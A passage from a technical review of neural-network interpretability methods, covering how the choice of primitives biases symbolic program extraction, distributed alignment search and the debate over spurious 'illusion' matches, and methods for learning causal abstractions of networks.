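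A nested formula is shorter. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, can be written as (p OR q) AND NOT (p AND q), which takes eight symbols, not counting parentheses, if p and q are variables. Parity is the XOR of two XORs, so p and q each stand for an eight-symbol formula. Each appears twice, and there are four operators, so the total is 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 symbols.

Now add XOR to the language. There are eight symbols, so each costs 3 bits:

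| Formula | Without XOR | With XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, full disjunctive form | 79 symbols, 222 bits | not needed |
| Parity, nested form | 36 symbols, 101 bits | not needed |
| Parity, as XOR XOR a b XOR c d | not available | 7 symbols, 21 bits |
| AND of all four bits | 7 symbols, 20 bits | 7 symbols, 21 bits |

Adding one primitive to the language shortens the description of parity by 80 bits, which makes parity about 10²⁴ times more probable under the prior, even though the network is unchanged. The AND of all four bits becomes slightly less probable, because each symbol takes more bits to encode when the alphabet is larger.

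The invariance theorem doesn't limit this gap, because these languages aren't universal. They can't define XOR once and reuse it. The nested form of parity grows to 148 symbols for 8 bits and 596 for 16, while the XOR form takes 15 and 31.

A language that writes each function as a table of answers would give yet another ranking. Four bits have only 16 possible inputs, so every table takes 16 bits, less than even the XOR formula, and all functions of four bits are equally simple. But the tables soon become long. For ten input bits, a table takes 1,024 bits and the XOR formula about 72.

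Many searches also limit the length of formulas. Neither of the parity formulas without XOR would fit within PySR's default of 30 nodes, which correspond to symbols in prefix notation. A search with this limit might instead return "at least one bit is 1, but not all of them", which takes 16 symbols and is right on 10 of the 16 inputs. The search would return this rule because XOR was missing from its primitives, and the rule doesn't describe how a network that computes parity exactly works. But it is readable, and someone could easily mistake it for a rough version of what the network does.

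### Primitives in real searches

*Deep symbolic regression* shows the same effect with the square root. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) compared a new search method with existing ones on a standard set of formulas. Most of the methods could use +, −, ×, ÷, sine, cosine, exponentials and logarithms, but had no square root and, for this formula, no constants. They could still express √x as

exp((x/(x + x)) · log x)

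where x/(x + x) is a roundabout way of writing ½. The table gives the share of 100 runs that recovered each formula exactly:

| Search method | sin(x) + sin(x + x²) | √x |
|---|---|---|
| Deep symbolic regression | 100% | 96% |
| Genetic programming | 91% | 5% |
| Eureqa | 100% | 0% |
| Wolfram | 1% | 71% |

The Wolfram tool's language includes powers and constants, so it can write √x as x^0.5. Its success with √x probably comes from this language, because it was by far the worst of the four on the sine formula. But the new method found the awkward version in 96% of runs, so a strong search can sometimes make up for a missing primitive.

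A missing primitive can be as simple as a constant. *GSR* (2022) reports that deep symbolic regression recovered sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 in 72% of runs but never recovered a harder benchmark formula that needs the constant 5, which it would have had to write as (x + x + x + x + x)/x. GSR, the paper's own method, fits constants directly and recovered both formulas in every run.

GSR had its own gap. It could use eˣ but had neither e⁻ˣ nor division, so it couldn't express sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. It typically returned

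x + 0.166x³ + 0.00865x⁵

These are almost exactly the first terms of the Taylor series for sinh(x), its standard polynomial approximation near zero. The polynomial is off by less than 0.1% at x = 1, but at x = 10 it gives 1,041 instead of 11,013. When the researchers added e⁻ˣ for a related problem, GSR recovered x·sinh(x) − 4/5 exactly.

The form allowed for an equation also affects what is found. Most methods look for y = f(x), but GSR also allows a function on the left, as in g(y) = f(x). When the researchers removed this option, the average error on their own test problems rose about a hundredfold. They had designed most of those problems to need it, and removing it made little difference on five that didn't.

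In tests like these, researchers know the answer and can choose a language to match. *A Greedy Search Tree Heuristic for Symbolic Regression* (2018) states that its functions were chosen so that the method could represent most of the test formulas. Tan and colleagues added cosine for the wave and the oscillator, whose solutions contain cosines, and allowed only +, − and × for the Lorenz system, whose equations need nothing else. This is fair when testing a method on a known law, but someone studying an unfamiliar network has no known answer to guide the choice of language.

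Tan and colleagues' oscillator formula, which lacks the small shift in timing, also shows the effect of length. They report the formula with complexity 13 for each of their three systems, but by their count, a formula that includes the shift has a complexity of at least 15.

The search language in the experiment on Llama's arithmetic may have lacked a necessary primitive. It had addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sine and exponentials, but no remainders or rounding. If Llama's mistakes depend on individual digits or on carrying, the language couldn't express them compactly. Sine was the only periodic function available, which may be why it appeared in the formula for multiplication.

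MIPS can write parity as a short formula because it can state a rule about how many inputs are 1. When a function treats its inputs differently, MIPS has only the long disjunctive form, which explains its six-clause formula for bitwise AND. Since parity has a short formula, the formula language is unlikely to be why MIPS failed on the parity of the last four bits. Michaud and colleagues don't give a reason, but if the network stores four bits, the huge number of ways to label its clusters is a more plausible obstacle.

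MIPS also uses program length to interpret the hidden states, keeping the cluster labels that give the shortest program. For binary addition, the rejected labellings describe the same clusters and the same transitions between them. For example, one bit could represent whether the output and the carry are equal, instead of the carry itself. So the clusters come from the network, but the carry variable comes partly from the preference for short programs.

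No set of primitives avoids these problems. *Operator Feature Neural Network for Symbolic Regression* (2024) describes the ideal as a set that can express everything and gives each function only one form. Real sets overlap. For example, x² can be written with a square operator or as x times x. Extra primitives shorten some formulas but enlarge the search, and the paper uses a compromise it calls "basically sufficient".

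### Learning primitives from earlier solutions

Instead of choosing all the primitives by hand, researchers can let a program build new ones. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that does this while solving a collection of tasks. It works in rounds, and each round has three phases:

1. The system searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with the most probable ones.
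2. It rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for pieces they share. It turns a shared piece into a new primitive if this shortens the library and all the programs taken together.
3. It trains a neural network to guess which primitives a task will need. Half the training examples are tasks it has solved, and half are problems made from random programs in its current language.

The rewriting matters because solutions often use the same idea without sharing any code. For instance, DreamCoder's first programs for doubling every number in a list and for subtracting one from every number looked different. After rewriting, both contained map, the operation that applies a function to every element of a list, and DreamCoder added it to the library.

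In the parity example, defining XOR as a new primitive takes eight symbols, or about 22 bits, and saves about 13 bits each time a program uses the XOR of two variables. Two uses therefore save more bits than the definition takes, although every other symbol in the collection now needs 0.19 bits more.

DreamCoder's new primitives build on one another. In one run, it learned to filter a list, used filtering to find the largest element, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. This program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

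DreamCoder also improved on 108 text-editing problems, solving 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. On drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, it solved nearly all the test problems, while versions that lacked either library learning or the guiding network solved at most 60%. Starting from arithmetic and basic list operations, it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. While learning them, it built primitives for vectors and a general inverse-square law, and it used that law for both gravity and electric force.

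These programs solved tasks directly and didn't describe networks. A similar library built from programs extracted from earlier networks could make familiar mechanisms much easier to find in new ones. But it would be biased towards the mechanisms in those earlier networks. DreamCoder's library, for example, contained polygons, circles and spirals after training on drawings of those shapes. An unfamiliar mechanism that couldn't use the library's additions would have a slightly longer description than before, because each primitive would have to be specified from a larger set.

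Starting with very few primitives reduces the influence of the designer's choices but takes much more computation. DreamCoder, given only a minimal set of operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. While doing so, it rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming.

### Do trained networks favour short programs?

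The choice of language would matter less if training tended to produce programs that were short in the languages people use. A theoretical argument supports something similar. When a universal machine runs random programs, it outputs a string of complexity K with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, so simple strings are much more likely than complex ones. If random weights behave like random programs, more weight settings will compute simple functions than complicated ones, and training should find the simple ones more easily.

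Simplicity here is relative to the machine that runs the program. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* describes a universal machine built to produce a string of zeros less often than any other string of the same length, so 00000000 is complex for that machine. A network's architecture is also a kind of machine, and the functions the network learns easily may not be short in Python or RASP.

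MIPS is an example of this mismatch. Michaud and colleagues deliberately included tasks involving maximum, minimum, majority and absolute value, which they expected to suit their networks' only non-linear operation, replacing negative numbers with zero. But their formula search had no maximum or minimum, and MIPS failed on both of those tasks even though the networks had learned them.

The best evidence that networks favour short programs comes from Huang and colleagues. In their main experiment, they extracted short programs from most of the networks that generalised to longer inputs and from none of those that did not. The failures make the pattern more convincing, because a method that always returned a short program could not distinguish simple networks from complex ones. However, the tasks were small, and the programs were written in a language that copies the operations of a transformer.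 The result supports a link between short programs and generalisation, which is a narrower claim than a general preference for short programs in training.

Other results suggest the opposite. Training sometimes missed a correct Transformer Program that the architecture could represent, and large Discrete Transformers gave much longer programs than small ones for the same tasks, because nothing in training discouraged the use of spare parts. Michaud and colleagues found that their networks usually stored integers along slanted directions with arbitrary offsets. Their explanation is that messy encodings far outnumber neat ones, and later layers can decode both equally well. If that's right, training tends to find solutions that are common among the possible weights, and these can take many symbols to write down.

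A readable answer may therefore reflect the search's preference for short programs more than anything in the network. This is probably true of Tan and colleagues' equations for the Lorenz system, which generalised better than the network. The researchers suspect the network had learned a patchwork of rules that worked only on its training trajectory. If so, the equations are a better model of the system but leave out the patchwork, which someone studying the network would want to know about.

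A score can remove such details. For example, a network might output the parity of four bits except when all four are 1, where it wrongly outputs 1. The formula "parity OR (a AND b AND c)" describes it exactly, with 13 symbols that take 39 bits in the language with XOR. Plain parity takes 21 bits, and naming the one exception among 16 inputs adds 4, for a total of 25. The search therefore returns plain parity with one error. That summary is sensible if the network computes parity with a small flaw but misleading if it memorised a list of cases and got one wrong, and the score is the same in both situations.

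### Checking for the search's bias

Researchers can test whether a result depends on the choice of language by repeating the search in several languages. They can remove primitives one at a time, add plausible alternatives and change the complexity assigned to each operation. SymTorch, for example, counts a sine as three nodes by default, and there's no deep reason for that number. If the same mechanism comes back each time, perhaps in a longer form, the choice of language probably didn't create it. If removing sine from the Llama experiment produced an equally accurate formula with some other error term, it would be hard to trust either term. Agreement is weaker evidence when the languages are similar. For example, parity would look complicated in every language without XOR, remainders or counting.

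Researchers should also publish the whole Pareto front. For Llama's multiplication, readers could then compare the plain product with the selected formula and see how much accuracy the sine term adds. They could also see whether the error falls sharply at one formula length, which suggests a real structure, or declines a little with every added symbol, which suggests that the search is only approximating the computation. But the front contains only formulas that the language can express within the length limit, so it can't reveal a missing primitive.

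The most direct test for that is to plant a mechanism that the language can't express and see what the search returns. GSR's attempt at sinh(x) was accidentally such a test, and it produced a convincing substitute. Researchers could do the same with networks, since compilers can already turn a known program into transformer weights. They could compile some programs that use an operation missing from the search language and others that the language can describe, then run the usual search on all the resulting networks.

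The methods would probably fail in different ways. MIPS would normally insert its placeholder and give visibly wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' method would reject any program that disagreed with the network too often. PySR always returns its best formula, however poor, so the user has to notice the problem. The number to report is how often a planted network gets a short, wrong program that passes the method's usual threshold. If that happens often, a short program extracted from an unfamiliar network deserves little trust, even when its accuracy looks good.

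## How is a proposed causal model matched to a network's internal states?

A short program is a more convincing description of a network if its variables correspond to the network's internal states. But a causal model doesn't specify where the network encodes each variable. "Left pair equal" could be encoded in one neuron, in a group of neurons or in a pattern spread across a whole layer. Interchange interventions can't test the model until someone has found an alignment map, which matches each variable to the part of the network that encodes it.

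### Trying groups of neurons

The simplest search tries swapping each group of neurons between inputs and keeps the group with the highest IIA, but the number of groups grows very fast with the size of the layer. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16. In Geiger and colleagues' tests each group took about a second, so trying them all would take 19 years. For groups of 32 in one of BERT's 768-number states, they estimate 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

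They therefore tried only groups of neighbouring neurons. On the equality task, the best of these reached an IIA of 0.60 for the model with both equalities. This search missed the whole-neuron match at 0.73 mentioned earlier, which came from learning a rotation and rounding it to whole neurons.

### Learning the rotation

The method that learns these rotations is called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. DAS then learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates a list of numbers without stretching it. Each training step works like this:

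1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the internal states h_b and h_s.
2. Rotate both states to get Rh_b and Rh_s.
3. In Rh_b, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from Rh_s.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R to bring them closer.

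For example, the hidden neurons of the tiny AND network from earlier hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The base (false, true) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (true, true) gives (0.60, 1.28). The right R turns these into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The final sum is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is above zero, so the network outputs true, as the causal model predicts.

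The loss is

loss(R) = −Σ log P(A(b, s) | b, s, R)

where the sum runs over pairs of base b and source s. A(b, s) is the causal model's answer on b when its variable takes the value it has on s, and P is the probability that the network gives this answer after the swap. Only R changes during training. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained on 640,000 examples, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

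### What the matched states contain

In a network with 16 hidden neurons per layer, using one coordinate per equality gave an IIA of 0.88 in the first layer, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. In the third layer, the IIA was at chance level, 0.50, however many coordinates were used. The network has presumably merged the two equalities into its answer by that layer. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training examples.

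Even a perfect score doesn't show what the matched coordinates contain. They might store the two objects themselves, which the network compares later. Geiger and colleagues tested this by learning a second rotation inside the "left pair equal" coordinates and looking for the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 0.51, so those coordinates seem to hold the relation between the objects rather than the objects themselves.

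BERT gave a different result on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. It reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But a second rotation, within the entailment coordinates, isolated the identity of the first word with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side, although the first score alone suggested that it had already compared them.

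Later versions of DAS automate more of the choices. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses Boundless DAS, which learns both the rotation and how many coordinates a variable needs. HyperDAS (2025) trains a separate network to predict where to intervene from a plain-language description of the variable. *PLOT* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to fit DAS at many places in a network by matching all the variables to candidate places jointly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible map in place of a rotation.

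### Comparing several causal models

Researchers can use DAS to search over several causal models by fitting an alignment map for each and comparing the scores, but someone still has to propose the models. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the highest-scoring model isn't always the most informative.

They trained GPT-2-small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly, and wrote seven causal models with one intermediate variable each. They then ran DAS on every layer:

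| Intermediate variable | What remains to be done | Where DAS found it |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y or Z | add the other two numbers | fully up to layer 4 |
| X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z | add the third number | only partly, between layers 4 and 11 |
| X + Y + Z | nothing | fully in every layer |

The last model matched best everywhere because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps. Among the partial sums, X + Y matched best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

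The middle layers are hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps give the predicted result, the causal model could be mostly right or seriously misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network may be at different stages of the computation for different inputs. They therefore divide the inputs into groups and assign a causal model to each group. For example, a combined model could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. Inputs that no informative model fits are assigned to the trivial model, X + Y + Z. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs assigned to informative models.

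To find the groups, the method tests every pair of inputs with each causal model, using each input once as the base and once as the source. A pair scores 1 if both swaps work, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A group's IIA is the average score of all its pairs. For each causal model, the method ranks the inputs by how many others they pair well with, and adds them to a group in that order as long as the IIA stays above a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

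In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, the better of two causal models has an IIA of only 0.29 over all the inputs. The method finds five inputs on which this model has an IIA of 0.45. The other causal model fails on every pair of the remaining three inputs, so the method assigns those three to the trivial model. The combined model has a strength of 62%.

Pîslar and colleagues analysed layer 7 of the addition network. When they required an IIA of at least 0.9, combined models covered more inputs than single ones, and the combination of all the causal models covered the most. At a threshold of 0.8, this advantage disappeared.

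The other task was to evaluate expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), with 64 possible inputs. A network could work from the inside out, or first apply De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as X OR NOT Y. Each causal model stored one intermediate value from one of these two procedures. In layer 10, when every swap had to succeed, some models covered at most half of the inputs alone but 75% in combination. The best reported combination covered 88%, although each of its two models covered less than half alone. One stored the operator in front of X, and the other stored X after both the inner and the outer operator had acted on it.

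A combined model always covers at least as many inputs as the best single one, because the method starts with the largest group that any single model covers and can only add to it. The method also picks each group using the same swaps that measure the group's IIA. Those swaps stay within a group, so they don't test what happens when the base follows one causal model and the source follows another. The groups are lists of inputs, with no penalty for long descriptions. A simple rule for which inputs belong in which group would be much better evidence that the network has several procedures.

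### Can the search create the variable it finds?

DAS also has a lot of freedom when it looks for a match to a single causal model. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because DAS then had enough random directions to choose from to partly steer the network.

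Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that something similar can happen in trained networks. Their smallest example turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is always zero.

Now swap the hidden state along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃ at all. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

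h_new = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

With x = 1 in the base and 5 in the source, (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the true variable would give the same output. But this swap activated h₂, which is normally dormant, using the difference between the inputs in h₁, which is disconnected from the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-small on sentences like the "Mary and John" example. The network has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this, but DAS still found a direction there that affected the answer. The table shows how much of the network's preference for the correct name each swap removed, and how often the network switched to the wrong name, as the swap intended:

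| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't affect the output by itself. MLPs have many dimensions that don't affect their output. This one has at least 2,304, because it has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues accept the direction in the full state as a real representation of name position, and they support this with further experiments.

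### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real representation can lie partly in dimensions that later computations ignore, because a network's activations can also vary along those dimensions. Removing the ignored part could therefore weaken a good match.

They illustrate this with the three-number network. The true direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, but only because the swap formula requires a direction of length 1 and the remainder is shorter. Rescaled to length 1, it gives exactly 5, so the example doesn't show that the test rejects true directions. The false direction also passes after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way. The example therefore shows that the test can't separate true from false directions in a network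 this small.

Their point about geometry doesn't depend on that calculation. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer of this small network would make the "false" direction the true one, but they think the distinction is meaningful in a real transformer because a similar rotation would have to mix separate components.

Wu and colleagues also object that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, when GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Their own runs gave nearly the same results, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the full state. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The preference is the more useful measure for this dispute, because the question is whether DAS can produce an effect that the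 MLP doesn't normally have. DAS clearly did produce one, though it was too small to count as a good match by IIA.

### Where the dispute stands

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each DAS result with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on. In six small language models, swapping the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

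Swapping part of an internal state can change the output more than swapping all of it, if swapping the rest would change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose two inputs' internal states differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole state moves the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves it by 1.207, because this also shifts the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If the output instead equals the second coordinate, the full swap does nothing, but a swap along the direction halfway between the two axes still moves the output by 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe.

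The usual DAS loss rewards such directions because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the predicted answer. At the last state before the output, DAS directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of a full swap, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the loss to aim for the full swap's effect, the typical difference fell to 3%. They say their comparison measures the excess but can't settle whether to call it an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues would, evidence of hidden causal structure.

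Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, side with Makelov and colleagues and argue that the problem is broader. A false match can join two directions that the network really uses, but for unrelated purposes, so it doesn't require a disconnected direction. In the language model Pythia-1b, they trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. Swapping in "woman" for "man" then favoured "are" over "is". Besides rotating, their maps could stretch and mix two of the rotated coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but didn't produce the match consistently, although the researchers prove that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

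A false match is harder to recognise when the causal model is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and the same kind of map found a "carry the one" variable in it. Swapping in the value "no carry" changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the causal model predicts. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, but if Llama relied on this variable to carry, the deletion should have caused many more errors.

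These results largely support Makelov and colleagues' warning for anyone who wants the algorithm a network runs on ordinary inputs, whatever the effect should be called. A high IIA from a trained map shows that the network can be steered as the causal model predicts, but not that it normally computes that way. Some researchers now add controls. For example, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only how far a DAS result exceeds swaps in random subspaces. That control is weak against false matches, because training can link unrelated directions and the random subspaces are untrained. The paper also tests whether a subspace learned on one type of case works on another, a test that an accidental link is less likely to pass.

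## Can the causal model be learned together with its match to the network?

Distributed alignment search can find where a network encodes a variable only after someone has proposed that variable. Without a proposal, a method has to find a high-level causal model H, a state map τ and an intervention map ω at the same time. The state map, a kind of alignment map, calculates the values of the high-level variables from the network's activations. The intervention map turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on H.

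*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an everyday example of a state map, which takes a dish with C grams of carbohydrate, F of fat and P of protein to its calories, Z = 4C + 9F + 4P. A dish with 50, 20 and 30 grams has 500 calories, and so does one with 80, 20 and 0. The intervention map therefore translates "serve the first dish" and "serve the second dish" into the same high-level intervention, "set calories to 500". This works if body weight depends only on calories.

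As in any causal abstraction, intervening and translating must give the same result in either order:

τ(P_L after i) = P_H after ω(i), for every allowed intervention i

Here P_L and P_H are the probability distributions of the low-level and high-level variables. If the equation holds, H is an exact transformation of the low-level model. Some choices of distributions can hide a mismatch, so a stricter definition, called a uniform transformation, requires a suitable high-level distribution for every possible distribution of inputs. Because perfect agreement is rare in practice, Saulus and colleagues also define an approximate transformation, in which the average distance between the two results is at most η.

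### Useless models that pass the test

A search that only requires agreement can succeed without learning anything. Suppose H has one variable that is always 0, τ turns every state into 0, and ω turns every intervention into "do nothing". Then both sides of the equation are always 0. At the other extreme, H can be a copy of the whole network, with maps that change nothing. A map with no limits on its form can also match almost any causal model to a network.

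Limiting the number of variables excludes the copy, and requiring H to predict the network's output excludes the constant. But a model with a single variable that stores the final answer meets both requirements, and this kind of model fitted best in Pîslar and colleagues' addition experiments. To get an algorithm with intermediate steps, a method needs further constraints, such as several variables with different roles and few links between variables and neurons. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by supplying part of the solution themselves.

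### When both levels are available

One laboratory might study lung cancer with three variables (smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer) while another records only smoking and cancer. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, assume that researchers have both causal models and know which variables correspond, but do not know how the values translate, such as which amounts of smoking in the first model count as "heavy" in the second.

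The method looks for the translation that minimizes the worst disagreement between the two routes across all the interventions of interest. Each high-level value must correspond to at least one low-level value, so the translation can't send everything to a single value. This rule works because the high-level model is fixed. A method that creates its own high-level variables could still create one with only one possible value.

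Even this limited problem has too many possible solutions to try one by one. Ten values can be sorted into three labelled, non-empty groups in 55,980 ways, and three such variables allow about 175 trillion combinations. The choices also affect one another, since the same translation of "smoking" has to work for every intervention that involves smoking. Zennaro and colleagues let each value belong partly to several groups and adjust all the translations together by gradient descent. They lower a temperature to push each value towards a single group, much as Friedman and colleagues did with Transformer Programs. They applied the method to data on battery coatings from laboratories in France and the UK.

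*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) doesn't require the high-level model in advance, but it does require a small dataset that records both levels at once. The method estimates τ from this dataset, uses it to translate a larger low-level dataset, and fits the high-level model to the result. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) also relies on information from both levels. For a neural network, this means that someone must already have named the high-level variables and worked out their values, which is most of what an automatic search is supposed to do.

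Massidda and colleagues prove another restriction for linear models. If researchers can set the high-level variables in every possible way, no low-level variable can contribute to more than one of them. This restriction is a poor fit for networks like the tiny AND network, where each neuron carries a mixture of both inputs.

### When someone has grouped the variables

Xia and Bareinboim's method needs only low-level data, but the user has to specify which low-level variables to group together and which combinations of their values are equivalent. In the nutrition example, the user groups carbohydrate, fat and protein and treats all combinations with equal calories as one value. The user also supplies assumptions about what can cause what. The method then trains a small neural network for each high-level variable to calculate it from its causes. A more flexible version learns how to represent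 each group, so the user doesn't have to specify which values are equivalent.

A bad grouping of variables makes the high-level model ambiguous. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of HDL and LDL. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on that rate.

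Xia and Bareinboim also give an example with insurance plans. Two plans are cheap, but customers with the first have their claims approved 90% of the time and customers with the second only 10%. "Give this customer a cheap plan" could therefore mean giving them either plan. They treat this high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones. One company in the example sells the first plan four times as often as the second, and the other company does the reverse. If customers get cheap plans in these proportions, approval rates are 74% at the first company and 26% at the other.

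The same problem arises whenever a method compresses a network's activations into a few variables. Many activation patterns will give a variable the same value, but they may affect the output differently.

### Completing a partial list of variables

Sometimes researchers know only some of the high-level variables. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026) presents a method for this case, which starts with the low-level causal graph and the known high-level variables, for example a medical treatment and its outcome. If other low-level variables influence both, the high-level model is missing a common cause and can get the treatment's effect wrong. The method adds high-level variables until no such causes are missing.

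A trivial solution is to turn every low-level variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome into its own high-level variable, but this makes the high-level model partly a copy of the low-level one. To exclude this, Massidda and colleagues accept only extensions in which removing any new variable would lose a common cause. But this condition doesn't guarantee the smallest model. In one of their examples, three low-level variables influence both the treatment and the outcome. Combining two of them into one new variable is enough, but giving each of the three its own variable also meets the condition, because removing any one would lose a common cause.

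Data can help choose between such extensions. The researchers prove that at most one extension meets a further condition on the strengths of the causal links, and that their method finds it if the regressions are exact. The method recovered the hidden variables from a limited number of samples on artificial systems that met the condition.

The method assumes that relationships are linear and that every low-level variable has some independent noise. Neural networks violate both assumptions, since their layers are non-linear and the input fully determines every activation. Starting from a partial list of variables could still be useful for networks, because researchers often know the input and output variables and want to find the ones in between.

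### Starting from one outcome

*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) introduces targeted causal reduction, a method for explaining scientific simulations. The method needs only one known high-level variable, the outcome Y, and looks for a few causes Z₁, …, Zₙ of Y, each a weighted sum of low-level variables. Its interventions are shifts, which add a number to a variable while its usual causes still affect it.

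The high-level model has a fixed form, Y = α₁Z₁ + … + αₙZₙ + β + noise. Training minimises

total loss = consistency + η₁ × overlap + η₂ × imbalance

where

consistency = average over i of KL( translated P_L after i ‖ P_H after ω(i) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they're the same. Both distributions cover Y as well as the causes. High-level interventions can't change Y directly, so any effect on Y has to pass through the causes. A constant Z therefore gives a high loss whenever the interventions change the outcome.

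The overlap term discourages two causes from using the same low-level variables. Without the imbalance term, the method could put all the weight on one cause and leave the others empty.

The state map and the intervention map can give very different weights to the same variables. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, suppose each variable equals the one before it plus some noise. The state map uses only X₃, because X₁ and X₂ affect Y only through X₃. The intervention map gives X₁, X₂ and X₃ equal weight, because adding 2 to any of them adds 2 to Y. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, where the outcome doesn't influence its own causes, Kekić and colleagues prove that the solution with one cause is unique apart from its scale.

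In one test, four objects of unequal mass, connected by springs, moved freely in two dimensions, and Y was the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal. The method found two causes, which corresponded to the horizontal and vertical motion of the whole system. It weighted the pushes on each object in proportion to its mass, as Newtonian mechanics requires.

### Explaining what a trained policy does

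In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues extended the method to networks that control machines. They added a small random shift to each action that a trained network chose and recorded the total reward. The new maps can be nonlinear, with a separate learned curve for each variable at each moment. A penalty keeps the distribution of Z close to a bell curve to make Z easier to interpret. They prove that an exact solution, if one exists, is unique apart from its scale and offset. The proof assumes that noise in the low-level system is additive and that Z has some effect on the outcome, which rules out a constant Z.

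For one network that swings a pendulum upright, the method found higher rewards when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. A second network often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the intervention map correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction would help. For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, the method found that swinging too early lowered the reward and that balls near the outer edge of the table were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls supported the second finding.

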